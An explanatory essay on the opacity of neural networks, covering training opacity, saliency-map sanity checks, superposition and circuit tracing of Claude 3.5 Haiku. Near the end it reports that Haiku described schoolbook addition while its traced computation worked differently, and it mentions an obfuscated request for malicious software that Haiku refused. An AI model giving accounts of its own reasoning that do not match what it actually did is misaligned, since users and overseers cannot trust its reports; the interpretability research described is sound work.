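# The opacity of neural networks and the charge that training them is alchemy

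## How a network is trained, and two ways of not understanding it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a computer program sets these parameters by running the network on examples, measuring how wrong the outputs are, and changing every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Engineers use such networks to recognise images, transcribe speech, write text and estimate medical risk.

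Anyone with a copy of a neural network can read all of its parameters, but the people who built it can seldom explain in understandable terms why it gave one answer rather than another. This is what most people mean when they call it a "black box". A separate complaint is that researchers adopted many training methods because they worked, and explained them later or not at all. In a December 2017 talk, the machine-learning researchers Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht called this "alchemy". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, replied that the charge was wrong. To judge who was right, one has to know what exactly people don't understand, and that requires knowing something about how networks work.

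### Units, layers and scores

A neural network is made of units, or neurons. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. One common function leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If a unit using this function has inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −0.1, and a bias of 0.1, the sum is 1.0 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8, so the unit outputs 0.8. If the second weight were −0.5, the sum would be −0.4 and the output would be zero.

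A unit's output is called its activation. The weights and biases are parameters, which are fixed after training, while activations change with each new input.

Units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the raw input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and each later layer takes the activations of the layer before it. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, so the extra layers would add nothing. In a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories, the last layer has one unit per category. The activations of these units are the scores, and the network's answer is the category with the highest score. If "dog" scores 4.1 and "cat" scores 3.8, the answer is "dog".

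A network's architecture consists of the number of layers, the number of units in each and the choice of nonlinear function. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe an architecture as a family of possible functions, one for every setting of the weights. Training is a search through that family.

### Loss and gradient descent

The search needs a measure of error, called the loss, which grows as the outputs move away from the correct answers. The goal of training is to lower the average loss over the training examples.

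A model with a single parameter is enough to show how. Let the output be w times the input. For the input 2 the correct answer is 6, so w ought to be 3, but training starts with w at 1. The output is then 2, and with the squared error as the loss, the loss is (6 − 2)² = 16. Calculus gives the slope of the loss at this point as −16: raising w will lower the loss. Gradient descent now applies this rule, again and again:

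new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The gradient is the slope or, in a model with many parameters, a list of slopes, one for each parameter. The learning rate is a factor that sets the step size. At a learning rate of 0.1, w moves from 1 to 2.6 and the loss drops from 16 to 0.64; one more step brings w to 2.92 and the loss below 0.03. At 0.01, two steps only reduce the loss to about 11.5. At 0.3, every step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started, so the loss climbs to 31 and then to 61. For this toy model, a line of algebra is enough to work out in advance that the loss rises with each step when the learning rate is above 0.25.

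Real networks follow the same rule with thousands, millions or billions of parameters at once. Backpropagation computes the gradient. It starts from the loss and works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much each parameter contributed to the error. A single backward pass yields all the slopes, which makes it practical to train large networks.

The program usually estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, because going through the whole training set for every step would take too long. A rule that turns gradients into parameter changes is called an optimizer, and many teams use a more elaborate one than the plain rule. Adam, a popular optimizer, scales the step separately for each parameter.

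A real network is harder to follow than the toy, both because it is larger and because its parameters do not move independently. Stein and Raidl describe a feedback loop in which the step for any one weight depends on the current values of potentially all the weights, and moving that weight changes the gradient for the others.

### Hyperparameters and the test set

People choose the learning rate for gradient descent, along with the architecture, the batch size and the probability distribution from which the program draws the random starting weights. These settings are called hyperparameters. There are few principles for choosing them, and Stein and Raidl report that modellers often have to guess a setting and then improve it by trial and error.

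A large network can reach a low loss on its training examples by memorising them, so researchers hold back some examples as a test set. They then compare the training error (how often the network is wrong on examples it trained on) with the test error (how often it is wrong on the held-back ones). A network with 1% training error and 20% test error has learned a good deal that does not carry over to new cases. The team usually accepts the network if the test error is low; otherwise they change the hyperparameters and train again.

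Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a low test error is evidence only of how a network will perform on more data of the same kind, because researchers typically split one pool of data at random into training and test examples. People may use the network in different conditions, and using it may change those conditions.

This cycle does not require anyone to explain anything. A team can try settings until the test error is low enough and then deploy the network.

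### Decision opacity and training opacity

Decision opacity is the inability to explain in understandable terms why a trained network produced a particular output. Suppose a photo app files a picture of a dog under "cats". An engineer can rerun the picture, print every activation and reproduce the mistake exactly. She would then have several million correct numbers, but still no explanation such as "the dog's pointed ears led the network to classify it as a cat".

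Training opacity, by contrast, is not knowing why a training method works or when it will fail. Suppose the same engineer is training the next version of the app, and the loss has stopped falling. A colleague suggests drawing the starting weights from a narrower distribution, because that helped on his last project. It helps again, but neither of them can explain why or predict whether it will help on the next project.

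The engineer is invented, but training really is that sensitive to small changes. Stein and Raidl collect several experiments that show this. In one, He and colleagues (2015) started the same network from two bell-shaped distributions that differed in a single number, and training succeeded from one but made no progress from the other. Glorot and Bengio (2010) found that for one nonlinear function, the choice between two starting distributions of the same type changed the test error by up to about 12 percentage points. Stein and Raidl compare this with the 13.7-point fall in the winning error rate over five years of ImageNet, the field's standard image-recognition contest. The figures come from different tasks, so the comparison conveys little beyond the size of the effect. Small changes to the training data can matter too. Koh and Liang (2017) altered one training image too slightly for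 a viewer to see, and the network trained with it reversed its answer on 16 of 30 test images. They designed the alteration to do damage, so the result is no guide to the effect of ordinary noise, but it does show that looking at the data is not enough to predict how the network will behave.

Some training failures can be partly explained. Poor starting weights can push a unit's input into a region where its nonlinear function is almost flat, so gradient descent barely changes the weights involved. If this happens to many units, training slows drastically or stops. The opacity of training is therefore a matter of degree, and an engineer who knows the mechanism behind one failure still cannot foresee the others.

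Writers use several names for the pair. Stein and Raidl write of "prediction opacity" and "learning opacity", and Lipton says that a method without training opacity has "algorithmic transparency". *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), on the use of such models in astronomy, recounts a similar split between opacity about how a network learns and opacity about what it learns. These distinctions do not match exactly. Stein and Raidl, for example, are concerned with how the weights change during training, which is only part of the question of why a method works.

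Either kind of not understanding can occur without the other. Suppose a linear model, which is a weighted sum with no hidden layers, predicts house prices from 100,000 measurements. Its training is well understood because, as Lipton notes, mathematicians can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution. Yet nobody can take in 100,000 weights and explain why the model gave one house a particular price. Lipton uses such cases to argue that a large enough linear model, rule list or decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network, contrary to the assumption that linear models are readable and neural networks are not.

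The reverse case is a network small enough to read. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden units. One hidden unit outputs the sum of the inputs, and the other outputs the sum minus one, or zero if that is negative. The final output is the first unit's output minus twice the second's. It is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise, and anyone can check all four cases on paper, so the network has no decision opacity. But gradient descent finds weights like these from some random starting points and gets stuck with wrong answers from others, and reading the finished network does not explain the difference.

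*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), an essay on AI in mathematics, places the opacity in the finished network and calls the training procedure transparent, since everybody knows that it lowers a loss by updating weights with backpropagated gradients. That is true of the steps, but Lipton's complaint is that researchers do not understand why the steps work as well as they do and cannot guarantee in advance that they will work on a new problem.

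### Secrecy, illiteracy and scale

People also call a system opaque when its owner will not show it to them, or when they lack the training to read it. In a 2016 article on machine-learning algorithms, Jenna Burrell distinguished these two sources of opacity, corporate or state secrecy and technical illiteracy, from a third, the scale and complexity of the systems themselves.

All three kinds of opacity can be present when a bank refuses a loan. The bank keeps its model confidential, so the applicant cannot see it. If a court ordered the bank to publish the model, she would probably be unable to read the code. She could hire an expert, but even with the code, the parameters and the training data, the expert might be unable to tell her why the model rejected her application. Disclosure ends secrecy, and education or a hired expert makes up for illiteracy, but neither removes the opacity that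 comes from scale. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) makes a similar distinction between "shallow" opacity, which affects users and the people whose data a system processes, and a kind specific to machine learning that also affects experts. Decision opacity and training opacity, as the terms are used here, both belong to this last kind.

Many things in science are hard to understand because researchers cannot get at them, but a neural network's developers wrote its update rule and can record every weight, activation and gradient at every step. Stein and Raidl conclude that the obstacle is complexity, not lack of access, and Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) agree in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*.

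Stein and Raidl use a one-line formula to show how a process can be fully visible and still hard to predict. Take a number x between 0 and 1, replace it with 4x(1 − x), and repeat. After ten rounds, a starting value of 0.51 leads to about 0.530, and 0.52 leads to about 0.996. Anyone with a calculator can follow each step, but almost nobody could have guessed the outcome without doing the sums. People who train networks likewise lack what Stein and Raidl call pragmatic understanding, the ability to foresee, at least in broad terms, what a choice will lead to without running the calculation. Decision opacity is similar, in that someone could read every parameter of a network, which would take more than thirty years for a billion parameters at one per second, and still not know what they do in combination.

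It is disputed whether this opacity can be removed. Stein and Raidl suspect that some of it is irreducible, because the sensitivity and feedback behind it are part of how networks learn. Their argument shows where the difficulty comes from, but it does not rule out finding simpler regularities at a coarser level, and they suggest looking there.

### The nine cases

Arguments about opacity tend to be general, so it is useful to check them against particular cases. The nine cases below all have a public record of what people did or argued. They cover both kinds of opacity and the practical use of systems that nobody fully understands.

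Two examples concern decision opacity. Researchers traced by hand how an image classifier reached a classification, and others traced an answer through a language model, a network that produces text. The question in both is how much of a decision people can explain with complete access to the network.

Rahimi and Recht's 2017 talk and LeCun's reply raise the question of whether engineers should accept methods they cannot explain. Four cases then test training practice itself:

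- A two-layer network on which gradient descent stalls: can the standard method fail on a problem that looks easy?
- Batch normalization, a widely used technique that rescales activations during training: can a method work while the accepted explanation for it is wrong?
- Reported improvements that disappeared once researchers tuned the older systems with equal care: how much apparent progress was real?
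- The learning rate: can theory take over from rules of thumb?

The last two are decisions about use. A model that estimated the risk of death from pneumonia set off a dispute over whether hospitals should rely on networks they cannot interpret. OpenAI had to use test results to decide whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which raises the question of how far testing can substitute for understanding.

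## Tracing one image classification by hand

Take an image of only two pixels, and a network that labels it "edge" if the two differ clearly in brightness and "flat" otherwise. The network has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, and its hidden units replace negative sums with zero. These are its twelve parameters at work:

- Hidden unit 1 = 1 × left − 1 × right + 0
- Hidden unit 2 = −1 × left + 1 × right + 0
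- "Edge" score = 2 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 0
- "Flat" score = −1 × unit 1 − 1 × unit 2 + 1

Suppose the left pixel has a brightness of 0.9 and the right pixel 0.2. The first hidden unit outputs 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The second gets −0.7 and outputs zero. The "edge" score is 2 × 0.7 + 2 × 0 = 1.4 and the "flat" score is −0.7 − 0 + 1 = 0.3, so the answer, after eight multiplications, is "edge".

In a network this small, the trace also explains the classification. Unit 1 measures how much brighter the left pixel is, and unit 2 measures how much brighter the right one is. Algebra shows that the network outputs "edge" whenever the difference in brightness is more than a third.

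A simple network for reading handwritten digits works the same way. The image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and each of 128 hidden units multiplies every pixel by a separate weight, which takes 100,352 multiplications. Ten output units, one per digit, each multiply the 128 activations by separate weights, which adds 1,280. One answer takes 101,632 multiplications in total. With a bias for each of the 138 units, the network has 101,770 parameters. Someone doing one multiplication a second would need a little over 28 hours, and would then have the network's answer and every intermediate result on paper.

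Nobody could finish tracing a current image model's classification by hand. *DINOv3* (2025), the paper that introduced Meta's model of that name, lists 6.7 billion parameters for the largest version and about 3.55 trillion arithmetic operations for one image of 256 × 256 pixels. At one operation a second, that would take more than 110,000 years. A computer could still produce the complete trace by printing the result of every operation. DINOv3 on its own turns an image into a list of numbers, but *CanViT* (2026) notes that the developers released the largest version with an extra layer that sorts images into the ImageNet categories, so it can also serve as a classifier.

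### Why the trace does not explain the answer

In *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience*, Gao and Ganguli (2015) asked what it would mean to understand an artificial network when researchers already have complete information about it.

The trace is hard to interpret partly because the intermediate values have no names. In the two-pixel network, it was easy to read "left brighter than right" off two weights. A hidden unit in the digit classifier has 784 weights, and training adjusted them only to lower the loss, not to make the unit match a word people use. The trace might correctly list the value of unit 57 as 2.31, but a reader couldn't tell from that what the unit detects.

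Naming each unit after whatever activates it often fails too, because many units are polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines these as units that respond to many unrelated features. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents internally. A prominent explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by letting the features overlap.

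Suppose, for example, that a layer can pass on only two numbers, but later layers need to know about three features: fur, wheels and text. Fur adds (1, 0) to the pair, wheels add (−0.5, 0.87) and text adds (−0.5, −0.87). To check for a feature, a later unit multiplies the pair by that feature's own two numbers, adds the products and replaces a negative result with zero. For a picture with only wheels, the checks correctly give 0 for fur, about 1 for wheels and 0 for text. For a picture with fur and wheels, the pair is (0.5, 0.87), and fur and wheels both come out at about half strength. So the scheme works well as long as the features seldom occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general conditions: only a few features are active on any one input, and the network can tolerate some interference.

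In this layer's trace, the second number is 0.87 both for wheels alone and for fur and wheels together, so we can't tell from it whether the picture contains fur. Wheels affect both numbers. We can't interpret the layer by reading one number at a time, because each number mixes several features and a feature can be spread over several numbers.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found both polysemantic units and cleanly readable ones in small artificial networks. Real networks have the same mixture. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, polysemantic units become more common in later layers. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition to carry over to real networks but are much less sure about the geometry they found. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* also questions their assumption that a feature is always a single direction, like the pairs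 above. Researchers have observed polysemantic units, but superposition is still a hypothesis about their cause.

Even when every feature has a name, the effect of one value depends on the others. In the two-pixel network, when the left pixel is 0.9, raising the right pixel from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the "edge" score from 1.4 to 1.2. When the left pixel is 0.1, the same change raises the score from 0.2 to 0.4. The digit classifier has 128 hidden units, each either at zero or above it, so there are up to 2¹²⁸ combinations, a number with 39 digits. Each combination has its own formula for how the pixels affect the scores.

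The position of a unit in the list carries no information either. Swapping two hidden units along with all their weights leaves every output the same. The 128 hidden units of the digit classifier can be arranged in 128! orders (128 × 127 × 126 × ... × 1), a number with 216 digits. Someone who learns what unit 57 does in one network learns nothing about unit 57 in another network that started from different weights. This is a smaller problem than the others, since a good explanation need not mention the order, but it means that no single list of what each numbered unit does can work for every network.

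### Saliency maps

Researchers have looked for ways to show which parts of the image mattered without doing the full trace. An account that a separate method produces after training is called a post-hoc explanation. In an early example, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) covered one part of a picture after another and recorded how the output changed. They wanted such tools because, without knowing how and why these networks worked, developers could only improve them by trial and error.

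*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) proposed the gradient saliency map, which needs only a single backward pass. If a class score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each pixel's weight would show how much that pixel matters. Very close to any given image, a deep network behaves almost like such a sum. For the digit classifier this is exact, as long as the image changes so little that no hidden unit switches between zero and a positive value.

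To make the map, the program:

1. runs the image through the network and picks a class, usually the one with the highest score;
2. uses backpropagation to find the slope of that score with respect to each pixel, while the weights stay fixed;
3. drops the minus signs, and for a colour image keeps the largest of the three values at each pixel;
4. displays the results as an image, with bright spots where a small change in the pixel would change the score most.

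In the two-pixel example, the "edge" score near the given image is 2 × left − 2 × right. The slopes are 2 and −2, but the map drops the signs and shows 2 and 2. It correctly shows that both pixels matter equally, but not that increasing the left pixel's value raises the score while increasing the right pixel's value lowers it.

Simonyan and colleagues expected the bright spots to fall on the object, and they entered the maps in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, where programs had to locate the object in an image. Their error was 46.4%. The winner's was 29.9%, but Simonyan and colleagues' network was trained only on class labels, never on object locations. So the maps did contain information about where the object was, but that doesn't establish that they show why the network chose the label.

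### The 2018 sanity checks

By 2018 there were many competing methods, and researchers often judged them by whether the maps looked sensible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed how badly this can mislead. Some of the saliency maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no network or training.

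They proposed two checks. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the last layer and working back to the first, and recomputed the map after each step. The weights hold what the network has learned, so a map that explains its answers should change a great deal. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. Such a network can only memorise the labels and does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should look different from those of a properly trained network. Adebayo and colleagues argue that if an explanation of a CT scan stayed the same after the diagnoses were assigned at random, it could not have explained anything about the link between scan and diagnosis.

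They ran the checks on Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, and on smaller networks for digits and clothing. The first check gave these results:

| Method | How it makes the map | When the weights become random |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the score for each pixel | Map changes: pass |
| Grad-CAM | Weights the last convolutional layer's activations by their average effect on the score | Map changes: pass |
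| Guided BackProp | Like Gradient, but discards negative slopes on the way back | Almost no change: fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies the Grad-CAM and Guided BackProp maps | Almost no change: fail |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each slope by the pixel's value | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Integrated Gradients | Averages the slopes between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies by the pixel change | Signs change, but the object stays visible |

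With shuffled labels, the Guided BackProp maps changed somewhat, but they still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer. Someone who saw only one of these maps could easily have taken it for a good explanation.

The mixed results have a simple cause. A digit image has a background of zeros, and zero times any slope is zero, so the background stays dark and the digit appears even if the slopes are random. Edges appear for a related reason. In a one-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filter all over the image, the slope at a pixel depends only on the filter and on which nearby units are above zero. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so edges show up in the map whether or not the filter has been trained.

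*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative. The result can also depend on how one compares two maps. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the method seems to fail on one common measure, because the maps from before and after randomization had a similarity of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. It passes on a second measure, because the most important tenth of the regions overlapped by only about 11%, hardly more than the 10% expected by chance.

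### Have the maps become more faithful?

A faithful map highlights the parts of the image that influence the output, and no others. It would be unfair to judge today's maps by the 2018 results, because researchers have since published many new methods and switched to new kinds of network.

*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) describes a test of Grad-CAM in which a program removed pixels from 200 images of hand signs, starting with those the Grad-CAM map ranked highest. The network's confidence fell about 2.6 times as fast as when the program removed pixels at random. The maps also collapsed when the last layers were randomised, as they should. *AgroVisNet* (2026) reports a similar collapse for a network that recognises plant diseases. But Grad-CAM had already passed this kind of randomisation test in 2018, so these results show that an old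 method still works on small specialised networks. The maps are also coarse. They located the hand but could not resolve the boundaries of individual fingers, which an explanation of a hand sign might well need to show.

Newer methods have done well on particular tests. The method in *Learn to Rank* (2026) matched or beat the best earlier ones at finding regions whose removal worsens the network's performance. On a common vision transformer (a network that cuts the image into patches and lets them exchange information), a method in *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) was better than every competitor at locating the object. But new methods can still repeat the old failure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduces SplitLRP, whose maps barely changed on two of three similarity measures after the network's last three layers were randomized.

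*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, testing 13 methods on eight image networks, from an older convolutional one to recent transformers. The ranking of the methods varied considerably between networks. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, the average agreement at locating the object was 0.35. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside a box around the object in 98% of images on the convolutional network, but in only 55% on one of the newer transformers. A random point would score about 60%, because the objects are large and central.

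That also means the high scores are less impressive than they look. Nishankar and colleagues therefore measured how much of the whole map lay within the object's exact outline. On three networks where Grad-CAM had scored 100%, it now scored between 51% and 60%, and none of the six methods they tested this way scored above 60% on any network. A random map would score 18%.

Those figures measure location, which is only a stand-in for faithfulness. If a network recognises a boat by the water around it, a faithful map will highlight the water and get a low score. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) reports that, across 11 networks and three sets of images, larger networks did not reliably produce maps that matched the regions people had marked. Some networks predicted well even though almost none of the map fell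 within those regions. In such cases, either the map was wrong or the network was relying on something it shouldn't have, and the score alone doesn't show which.

Faithfulness is also hard to measure directly. Nishankar and colleagues used a standard measure that changes groups of pixels and checks whether the resulting changes in the score correlate with the map. All 13 methods came out close to zero, and a statistical test detected no difference among the 11 that had results for every network. They blame the measure more than the maps, and they used a single random seed and fewer repetitions than the default. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), the result of a test that removes pixels can depend on the size of the removed pieces, what fills the gap, and whether the test tracks the predicted class or the true one. A picture with grey squares is also unlike anything the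 network trained on, so the network may fail for that reason alone.

Some methods clearly beat guessing on some networks, but there is no good evidence of general progress since 2018, partly because researchers don't agree on how to measure it. This matters more than it used to because, as *Playing the Network Backward* points out, people now use such maps to correct networks as well as to inspect them.

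### A short recipe and a long result

If neither the full trace nor a map gives the reason for an answer, perhaps people are trying to understand the wrong thing. The neuroscientists Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording argued along these lines in 2019. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network's millions of weights hold what it has learned about many kinds of object, and they are far harder to understand than the code. Lillicrap and Kording conjectured that brains are similar, and that neuroscientists would do well to study how brains develop and learn.

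The argument depends on how much one can shorten a description. A list of the first million even numbers is long, but the phrase "the first million even numbers" describes it completely. A phone book has no such summary, because no rule generates the names. A network that recognises a thousand kinds of object has to store something about what each looks like, and it may be more like the phone book. In that case the training recipe has a short description but the trained network does not, and even the best tools will not find one.

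The best objection is that the recipe doesn't explain why a network gave a particular answer. Suppose two students run the same 100 lines on the same digits from different random starting weights. Their networks agree on nearly every digit, but one reads a smudged digit as a 4 and the other as a 9. The code can't explain the disagreement, since both students used the same code. Adding the starting weights and the training data to the recipe would mean it was no longer short. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) gives the training data for the largest DINOv3 as 1.7 billion images. Running the full recipe again would also only reproduce the network, without explaining its answer. Lillicrap and Kording could fairly reply that they were comparing two routes to understanding a network as a whole, and never promised a reason for each decision. That may be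 enough for a neuroscientist, but it is little use to a patient who wants to know why a network flagged her scan.

It is also doubtful whether anyone understands the recipe. *What Does It Mean to Understand?* (Ierusalem and Senin, 2019), a direct reply, proposes that people understand neural networks only if, when told that the best model for a task has 100 layers, they can answer that 101 would be better. Most engineers would fail such a strict test in their own field. But the complaint behind it is reasonable, because reading 100 lines of code is different from knowing what will happen if one of them changes.

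A network with a large number of weights may still have a short description. Gao and Ganguli give the example of a simulated network of 5,000 units whose activity stays within six dimensions, so six numbers describe its state at any moment. That network is linear, though, and so much simpler than an image classifier. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses "grokking", in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later, quite suddenly, starts to get new ones right. Measures of its internal complexity typically fall as this happens, as if a general rule had replaced a long list of cases, but what remains may still be too long for a person to read. Researchers who trace answers through language models are looking for short, partial descriptions, one answer at a time.

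## Tracing an answer through a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For each new token, it scores every token in its vocabulary. An explanation of an answer can therefore start with the narrow question of why a particular token scored highest.

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published what is probably the most developed method for answering that question. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model from October 2024.

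Haiku is a transformer with two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers consist of units much like those in the digit classifier, and process each token's information separately. Each token also has a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Circuit tracing replaces the MLP layers with something easier to interpret and leaves the attention layers unchanged.

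### A readable substitute

The units in the MLP layers are typically polysemantic, so a list of their activations explains little. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers using a very large set of new units, only a few of which are active at once. They call these units features and hope that each will represent a single property of the text.

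Like an ordinary unit, a feature computes a weighted sum, here of the residual stream at its own layer, but its activation is zero unless the sum is above a threshold. The feature then multiplies its activation by a set of learned weights and adds the results to the substitute's version of the MLP output, at its own layer and at every later one. Training lowers this loss, summed over all layers:

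loss = (original MLP output − substitute's MLP output)² + λ × penalty for active features

The first term shrinks as the copy gets closer. The penalty grows with a feature's activation but soon levels off, so a few strongly active features add less to it than many weakly active ones. The hyperparameter λ sets how much accuracy the training gives up for fewer active features.

The largest substitute for Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active at each token. The loss does not refer to meaning, but many features respond to something people have a word for. Researchers label a feature by reading passages where it is active and checking which output tokens it makes more likely. Features in early layers often respond to particular words, and those in late layers often make particular words more likely. The features in between are more abstract and harder to label.

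The copy only roughly matches the original model. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP layers of a small 18-layer research model with their largest substitute, and the most likely next token stayed the same in 50% of cases. This was a hard test, because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The reconstruction error was 11.5% for the small model and 21.7% for Haiku.

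For each prompt they study, the researchers make a corrected version of the substitute. They run the original model, record how far off the substitute is at every layer and token, and add the differences to the substitute as fixed numbers. They also reuse the original's attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on each earlier one. The corrected substitute produces exactly the same scores as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is no evidence that the explanation is right. The two networks could still reach the same scores in different ways.

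### From the substitute to a graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of how the corrected substitute gets from one prompt to one output token. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the corrections (known as error nodes) and the most likely output tokens. The number on each arrow is the source node's activation times the weight between the two nodes.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the contributions to a feature add up. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 1.2 from a "Texas" feature, 0.9 from a "say a capital" feature, 0.3 from a "Dallas" feature and 0.6 from error nodes. The total is 3.0, of which Texas supplies 40%, Dallas 10% and the errors 20%. Suppose also that the Texas feature gets 75% of its own input from Dallas and the rest from errors. The influence of Dallas on the Austin feature, both directly and through Texas, is then 10% +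 40% × 75% = 40%. The influence of the errors, which nobody can interpret, is 20% + 40% × 25% = 30%.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program calculates influence along every path and removes the nodes and arrows that matter least to the output. The default settings typically remove about nine tenths of the nodes and reduce the behaviour explained by about 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

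Researchers then group features by hand. In one example, the model completes the acronym of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group. Three features respond to "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so the researchers treat the three as one. This grouping produces the simple diagrams in the published papers, which show less than the pruned graphs do.

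### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it correctly completed with "Austin". Haiku might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data, or it might have identified the state first and then the capital. The graph has paths of both kinds. Dallas features promote Texas features, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin", but Dallas also connects directly to Austin.

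The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers calculate what a group of features contributes to Haiku's own MLP outputs, replace that contribution with a negative multiple of itself, and let the rest of the network run. When they suppressed the Dallas group, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" group, Haiku completed the sentence with something that was not a capital.

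The researchers got stronger evidence by swapping one state's features for another's. When "Oakland" replaces "Dallas" in the prompt, California features activate and Haiku answers "Sacramento". The researchers then suppressed the Texas features on the original Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and Haiku again answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, this change should not have produced California's capital. Haiku therefore does use the state as an intermediate step, at least for this prompt.

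The tests are much coarser than the graphs. Researchers usually change a whole group of features at once and report the range of layers where the effect is largest. Some of the agreement between the tests and the graphs is also automatic, because the procedure holds certain layers at values that follow from the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output.

Ameisen and colleagues also checked the graphs more broadly by comparing the predicted influence of one feature on another with the measured effect. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 means the order matches perfectly. They then made the same changes in the corrected substitute and in the original model. One layer later, the effects had a similar direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but the discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers, so a short link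 in a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from these successes. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding a graph takes a few hours of human effort even for a prompt of only tens of words, and the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. Each graph also covers just one token of the answer. At three hours per graph, a 300-token answer would take 900 hours, although many tokens would need no explanation.

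The method takes attention patterns as given, which is a major gap. A graph can show what information moved from one token to another, but not why it moved. In a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, Haiku correctly picked option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but it did not show how the network had singled out 1945, because that step depended on the attention patterns.

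Sometimes the error nodes hide nearly all of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malicious software, using scrambled spelling and capitals in the request, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

An answer can also depend on a feature that is inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features, which promote declining to answer and are active by default. Other features suppress them when a question mentions a well-known person. To explain why the model invented a fact, a researcher has to find out why the "can't answer" features were off, but the graph omits inactive features unless someone thinks to add them.

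The feature labels may be wrong or too broad. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all of them, so a label such as "say 'during'" would hide differences between contexts. For two-digit addition, they plotted each feature's activation on all 10,000 problems and found many mistakes in the labels they had based on text examples alone.

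Two medical examples show how much the results can vary. Given a description of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, Haiku suggested asking about visual disturbances. In the graph, the path to this answer passed through features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never named. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features, Haiku suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which fits a different diagnosis that also appeared in the graph. For a man with fatigue and swollen ankles, Haiku suggested asking about chest pain, but they could not tell from the graph whether the network was weighing one diagnosis against another.

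### Asking the model instead

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from what the graph shows, though asking for one takes much less work than tracing. Haiku correctly gave 95 as the sum of 36 and 59. When the researchers asked how it had got there, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. In the graph, however, some features estimate that the sum is near 92, others use the final digits 6 and 9 to compute that it ends in 5, and the two results combine to give 95.

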